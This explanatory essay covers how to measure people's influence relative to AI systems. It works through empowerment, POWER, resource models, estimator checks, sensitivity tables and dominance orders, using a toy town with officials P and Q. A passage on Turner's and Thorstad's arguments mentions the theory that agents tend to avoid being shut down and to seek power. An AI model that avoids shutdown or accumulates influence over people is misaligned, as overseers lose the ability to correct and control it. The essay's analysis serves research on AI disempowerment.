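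When a person is writing text, a language model can estimate how much each choice of word matters from how predictable it is. A word can't carry more information about the future than it carries in total, so the unpredictability of a person's next word is an upper bound on the effective empowerment of writing it. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) estimate this unpredictability as −log₂ of the probability that a language model gives to the word the person actually wrote. A word with a probability of 90 per cent scores 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1 per cent scores 6.6 bits. A poor language model raises the average score, so the average is still an upper bound, although the score for a single word may be too low.

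They used the estimate to train a programming assistant to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer is likely to have a decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred it to an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, where much of the code is routine.

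The estimate can greatly overstate influence. Someone who types ten random digits into a file that nobody reads scores 33 bits without affecting any outcome. The estimate can also miss influence completely, because it is an upper bound only on effective empowerment. If Q has approved every road for years, the word "yes" is almost perfectly predictable and scores close to zero, even though Q could still say no.

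### Resources and composite indices

Resource holdings are easy to count, but converting them into influence requires a model of what they can buy. Heitzig and Potham offer a simple one. The world has a number of yes/no features, and the person who controls each feature tosses a coin unless someone pays one unit for a particular result. Each goal requires some combination of features to turn out a certain way. With ten features, one goal for every combination and ζ = 2, their formula gives:

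| Units of money | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 |

Even someone with no money has 3.1 bits of power, because luck fulfils some goals. Doubling money from one unit to two adds 1.6 bits, but doubling from five to ten adds only about half a bit. So a person with half as much money as another may have almost as much power or considerably less, depending on how much there is to buy.

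Shares of resources can be a misleading measure of influence even when everyone's holdings are recorded correctly. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot opens boxes of switches, each controlling one aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of them. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that people can't use would delay the next box. If each box contains four readable switches and six others, the person has 20 switches after five boxes and the robot has 30. The person's influence has risen from zero to 20 bits, but the robot holds 60 per cent of the switches. Whether this is good for the person depends on what the robot might do with its switches.

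Composite indices, such as the proposed AI Power Disparity Index, combine several indicators into one score. They can show which parties lead on many indicators at once, and readers can inspect the indicators used. But adding up scores allows a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another, and influence often doesn't work like that. Suppose a company needs both money and a permit to build a data centre. One company scores 90 for money and 0 for permits, and another scores 40 for each. The first has the higher average, 45 against 40, but can't build the data centre. An index can also give one factor too much weight. If it includes revenue, market value and number of employees, it counts company size three times.

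### Heavy use and rubber stamps

The share of people or firms that use AI is probably the easiest figure to obtain. It tracks exposure, or how many decisions an AI system could affect. A closer substitute for influence is the share of an AI system's recommendations that people approve without changes.

An approval rate doesn't prove that a person has control. If Q approves 99 per cent of an AI system's road plans, Q may be reading every plan and the system may have learned what Q wants, or Q may have stopped reading them. Q could also reject one plan in ten without reading any. In the programming study, people accepted a larger share of the suggestions from the assistant that was designed to leave decisions to them. Ellis and colleagues also warn that people may accept code that looks right but contains a bug. Their score for simulated tests therefore counts only working programs and deducts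 for the text that the programmer had to read and write.

Critics of these substitutes object that people can rely heavily on AI without losing influence. People have always delegated work, and heads of government keep their power when others draft their letters. Suppose an AI system prepares all of Q's road plans, so that Q has time to decide on four roads a year instead of one. Q's empowerment over a year then rises from 1 bit to 4. The two-agent experiments on the 3×3 grid offer some support for this objection. When both agents had identical rewards, the human had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions swapped (0.914), so it gained more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own.

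The objection is right that use alone doesn't show a loss, but that result depended on the AI having exactly the same goals as the human. Q's 4 bits similarly depend on the AI system doing what Q decides. If Q's staff can still plan one road a year by themselves, Q can dismiss the system and keep at least 1 bit. If the staff have left and nobody else knows how to plan a road, Q can't replace the system. The adoption rate is 100 per cent in both cases, so an assessor has to find out whether the town could still build a road without the system.

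## Checking a result before relying on it

Exact calculations, sampled estimates and simpler substitutes all produce a number, and the number itself doesn't show whether it is any good. An assessor can check it in this order:

1. Run the estimator in worlds where the true answer is available.
2. Look for outcomes that add many bits but don't matter to anyone.
3. Change each modelling choice, separately and together, and recalculate.
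4. Report the whole range, and whether the ranking of the parties holds across it.

P and Q have exact values, so checking them mostly involves the last two steps. In larger worlds, the estimator may fail, which would make the result unreliable whatever the modelling choices.

### Worlds with a known answer

Song and colleagues compared EELMA's estimates with directly counted values in two small games. EELMA ranked individual states well, with a typical error per state of 0.06 bits in one game and 0.16 bits in the other. Errors that leave a ranking intact can still distort a share, because a share depends on the size of each estimate.

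A good result on a 5×5 grid may not carry over to a larger world, so the assessor can also build large artificial worlds whose answer is known from their design. For example, the answer for a town with 100 independent road decisions must be 100 bits.

Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, show why such tests are necessary. They used a neural estimator of mutual information to study what a protein language model retains about interactions between mutations. Their first run suggested that the model loses more information about complex interactions than about simple ones, with a difference of −0.107. A second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017, and the sign of the difference depended on how they made the random pairings. For one part of the calculation, the two runs gave scores of −0.064 and +0.623. When the researchers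 reran that part, one computer reproduced the first score exactly and another reproduced the second, so repeating the run on a single machine would have hidden the problem.

They then tried three other estimators, two of which gave stable answers across seeds. They also planted a signal of known strength in artificial data with 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions. All three estimators gave stable answers on this data but recovered much less of the signal than they should have. An estimator that was given the signal's location recovered 93 to 99 per cent of it, so the signal was detectable. An assessor who checked only that repeated runs agreed would have accepted the low figures.

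If the true answer isn't available, an assessor can still check whether the estimates obey the rules of mutual information. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) proposed three tests of this kind, using images:

- The estimate should be zero for unrelated images, and should not fall as more rows of the same image become visible.
- Adding a processed copy of data that the estimator already has should not change the estimate.
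- Two independent pairs of images should give twice the estimate for one pair.

*Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) reports that almost all the estimators it compared passed the first two tests, but none passed the third. Failing the third test can distort influence shares. For example, if an estimator is right about P's 2 bits but gives 3 bits for four road decisions instead of 4, it puts P's share over four years at 40 per cent instead of 33.

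The estimate also shouldn't depend on how much data the assessor collected. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, repeat the estimate on smaller parts of the data and extrapolate to an unlimited amount. For example, if 250, 500 and 1,000 samples give 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1 bits, the error seems to halve whenever the data double, which suggests a true value of 2.0 bits. If the extrapolation fails, their procedure flags the estimate as unreliable. The procedure worked with as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, but it requires that a small number of underlying quantities account for the relationship, and nobody knows whether that is true of people's influence over a society.

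### False signals

An estimator can pass all these tests and still count the wrong things, as EELMA did with invalid tool calls and SEE with tiny movements. To catch this, the assessor can list the outcomes that contribute the most bits, merge those that make no difference to anyone, and recalculate. In the town example, merging the 16 kerb designs lowers Q from 4.09 bits to 1, which shows that differences between the designs accounted for most of Q.

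It also helps to compare the estimate with a simple measure of how varied the agent's states are. In the customer-service tasks, the variety of states an agent visited had a correlation of −0.71 with its reward, while Song and colleagues found a correlation of +0.71 for EELMA's estimate. If an estimate closely follows variety, it may be measuring erratic behaviour instead of control.

Low scores need checking too, since P's habit of choosing red gives zero effective empowerment whether or not the other tins are usable.

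### The officials under every combination of choices

The table gives P's share of the officials' combined empowerment. In the last two columns, the builders carry out 90 per cent of Q's decisions and reverse the rest.

| Differences that count | 1 year, all carried out | 4 years, all carried out | 1 year, 90% carried out | 4 years, 90% carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours and every road | 67% | 33% | 79% | 48% |
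| Dark or light, and every road | 50% | 20% | 65% | 32% |
| Roads only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four colours only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P leads in seven cells, Q leads in eight, and they tie in one. These counts depend on which rows the table includes, so they aren't odds. Adding another row that ignores roads, for example, would give P four more wins. The full range of 0 to 100 per cent isn't useful on its own, but the table shows what produces it. If the town agrees that all four colours and every road count, the range narrows to between 33 and 79 per cent, and most of the remaining spread comes from the horizon.

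Changing the measure has less effect here. If we use POWER with uniform rewards and assume all decisions are carried out, P's share is 55 per cent for one year's options and 46 per cent for four years'. As with empowerment, P leads over one year but not over four, though the margins are much smaller.

The assessor should also calculate where the ranking changes. Over four years, Q is slightly ahead of the officials if the builders carry out 90 per cent of decisions, but the two are level at 89 per cent. Measuring that rate with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 3,600 decisions, and Q makes one a year. The assessor should therefore report that cell as a tie.

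Changing one choice at a time can miss a combination of changes that overturns the result. Suppose the assessor starts from the 79 per cent in the top row. P still leads if only the partition changes (65 per cent) or only the builders' reliability changes (67 per cent), but not if both change. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) describes a method that avoids this problem for composite indices by varying the weights, the treatment of missing data, the choice of indicators and how they are combined, all at the same time.

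*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how well countries are prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, illustrates how to report such tests. It cites Saltelli's warning that composite indices without them can be "constructed to tell any story". Moving the two largest weights by five percentage points hardly changed the ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.99. An extreme change of weights still gave a correlation of 0.957, but moved ten countries or territories into a different tier. A high correlation can therefore hide changes that matter to the places concerned. With only two parties, the rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, so it doesn't show how close the result was.

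Another method is to draw the weights at random. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) did this for a ranking of countries and found that the United States and China seemed to keep their places, while most other positions were not robust. For the officials, one could multiply P's bits by a random weight for colours and Q's by a random weight for roads, both between 0 and 1. P then leads in 75 per cent of draws at one year and 25 per cent at four. But this assumes that the town is as likely to care mostly about colours as mostly about roads, and its residents may know that one is more likely.

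### How a share can go wrong

Dividing one party's estimated influence by the sum of both parties' estimates can also give a misleading share, even when each estimate is sound. Suppose two parties have 10 bits each, and the assessor's method captures 90 per cent of one party's influence and 50 per cent of the other's. The estimates are then 9 and 5 bits, which are valid lower bounds, but the first party's share appears to be 64 per cent instead of 50. Because a share calculated from two lower bounds can be too high or too low, it is not itself a bound.

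Unequal bounds are likely when one party is an AI system with complete logs and the other is a population without them. The cap on contrastive estimates can also distort a share. With a cap of 10 bits, two parties with 100 and 12 bits of influence appear to have equal shares, although the first party's true share is 89 per cent. If the assessor improves the method for only one party between two reports, that party will appear to have gained influence.

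Bounding a party's share of influence also requires upper bounds. An agent that makes n yes/no decisions can have at most n bits of influence, however it reacts to events. Suppose two parties have lower bounds of 9 and 5 bits, and each made ten such decisions. Each then has at most 10 bits, so the first party's share is between 9/19 and 10/15, or 47 and 67 per cent. The true share is within that range, but because the range includes 50 per cent, it doesn't show which party has more influence. For a person with an enormous number of possible actions, this upper bound is too loose to help.

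A party's share of influence also depends on the unit. If P has 2 bits and Q has 4, P has 33 per cent of the bits but 20 per cent of the options, because 2 bits is 4 options and 4 bits is 16. The gap can be much larger. With 30 bits against 40, a party has 43 per cent of the bits but only 0.1 per cent of the options. The unit can also change the trend. If P and Q each gain one bit in the first example, P's share of the bits rises from 33 to 38 per cent, while its share of the options stays at 20 per cent.

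The result also depends on where the scale starts. P's share by POWER rises from 55 to 64 per cent if the assessor first subtracts the 0.50 that an official with no choice would have.

A ranking is safer than a share because changing the unit or the starting point never changes who is ahead. If readers want to know by how much, the assessor can report the difference in bits. "Q has 2 bits more than P" means that Q has four times as many options. Reporting the difference also avoids dividing by a total, which may not represent what the parties can do together.

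### Rankings that hold for every goal

Some comparisons don't depend on which measure the assessor chooses. Oberman uses a *dominance order*, in which position A is at least as powerful as position B if the agent could induce from A every future it could induce from B. A future here is the expected share of discounted time the agent spends taking each action in each state.

This is true exactly when the agent can do at least as well from the first position whatever its goal. If the first position offers every future that the second does, its best future can't be worse. Conversely, suppose the second position offers a future that the first lacks. The futures available from each position form a convex set, because an agent can also choose at random between plans. By a standard theorem, a flat boundary can therefore separate the missing future from the set of futures the first position offers.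 That boundary corresponds to a goal for which the missing future is better than anything in the set.

A measure is *monotone* if it never falls when an agent gains futures. All monotone measures agree with the dominance order wherever it ranks two positions, although some may give a tie. Potential empowerment is monotone because the agent can ignore the extra futures. Average optimal value is monotone because no goal's best value can fall. But a measure that allows for mistakes may not be monotone. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person with 19 options can lose power by gaining more options.

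P and Q can't be ranked this way because only P can turn the bridge blue and only Q can build a road. That is why the share can reach 0 or 100 per cent when only one of these differences counts.

But we can compare Q's position with its earlier one. Over four years, Q can produce 16 road layouts. If the town takes away the fourth decision and leaves that site empty, Q can produce only eight. Empowerment falls from 4 bits to 3, and POWER falls from 0.94 to 0.89. Because all eight layouts were possible before, no monotone measure can rise.

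If every layout that Q can produce now was also possible before, this remains true when the assessor groups layouts together. Grouping can turn a strict loss into a tie, as it does if only the bridge's colour counts, but it can't turn a loss into a gain.

Changing the time horizon can change whether one post dominates another. Suppose Q is offered another post that controls nothing this year and a ferry next year. Over one year, Q's present post dominates because it allows an empty site or a road, while the other allows only an empty site. Over two years, neither dominates because only the other post allows a ferry and only the present one allows a road.

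A result can also fail when the model changes. Suppose the town gives Q's fourth decision to an AI system that builds the road only if traffic will be heavy, which Q can't predict. Q no longer controls that road, but it now gets built exactly when drivers need it, which Q could not have brought about alone. The dominance order therefore no longer ranks Q's positions before and after the handover. If the system decided by coin toss, the order would still rank them, because Q could have tossed a coin too. So the order can't determine whether handing a decision to a better-informed system is a loss.

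Oberman avoids this problem by comparing what a person can guarantee when they follow an AI adviser a fraction ε of the time and otherwise act on a plan that ignores the advice. Raising ε can't increase what the person can guarantee for any goal, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway. An adviser with ε = 0.2 can behave exactly like one with ε = 0.1 by making half of its recommendations match what the person was about to do, so its worst behaviour is at least as bad. This conclusion doesn't depend on choosing a goal or an average over goals. It is not known whether it also holds for people who use the advice to improve their own plans.

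### The comparisons left undecided

Most positions can't be ranked by this kind of inclusion. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who is mobile. Tarsney thinks real options will "rarely if ever" satisfy inclusion, because nearly every choice means giving something up.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. The proof compares two positions, each with four possible outcomes. In the first, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, the agent can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent who would be happy with any outcome but one does better in the first position, where it is certain to be happy, than in the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent who wants only one outcome does better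 in the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

The measures also rank these positions differently. Empowerment is higher for ruling out an outcome (0.42 bits) than for raising the chance of one (0.21 bits). POWER with uniform rewards is 0.60 for both. Goal-attainment power, with single outcomes as goals and ζ = 2, is lower for ruling out an outcome (−1.2 bits) than for raising the chance of one (0 bits).

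Turner and colleagues rank more positions by allowing relabelling, so that one position can outrank another if it contains a copy of the other's options. P's four colours then outrank Q's single road decision, but after four years Q's 16 layouts outrank P's colours. Relabelling treats a colour and a road as interchangeable, so trivial differences can decide the ranking. Thorstad illustrates this with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The reasoning that predicts that agents will avoid being shut down then also predicts that they will tend to enter Dreamland. Merging Dreamland's states into one would reverse the ranking, which can't happen with plain inclusion.

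One person's menu may contain another's more often within institutions that share out a single list of goods. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) considers rules for assigning objects to people. If people choose in turn, each picks from the objects that remain, so each person's menu contains the menus of everyone who chooses later. Under many other assignment rules, one person's menu contains another's whenever the first person can affect what the second gets. But P and Q choose different kinds of things, as do most people and AI systems, so these results don't help to compare them.

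### Why accept a single number anyway

Some decisions need a number. For example, a rule to pause an AI system's deployment if people's influence falls by a tenth can't work with an order that leaves most cases undecided. Oberman acknowledges that the dominance order can't support an index or a threshold by itself.

The order can also miss a gradual loss. Suppose that every year the town takes one road decision away from Q and lets Q choose the design of one more lamp post. Q gains something each time, so the order never shows a loss, even after Q has no say over roads. Counting this as a loss requires judging that a road matters more than a lamp post. Whoever decides whether to act on the change will have to make that judgment, even if nobody puts a number on it.

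The objection is that people will treat a disputed number as a fact, or choose the assumptions that give the answer they want. An assessor who has seen the table can justify any figure from 0 to 100 per cent. Assessors can partly prevent this by fixing the partition, horizon, model and unit before calculating anything, and by publishing the full table with the headline figure. The people whose influence is at stake should help choose the weights. If the townspeople say how much they care about colours compared with roads, the assessor can compare P and Q on that basis, and anyone who disagrees can object to a stated weight.

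A number also works better for following one party over time than for comparing two. If the assessor uses the same method at both dates, many of its faults will affect both results alike, but not all, because people's habits and the estimator's accuracy can change. The assessor can then use the dominance order to check the number. If Q loses a decision and gains nothing, but the reported influence rises, either the estimate is wrong or the measure isn't monotone.
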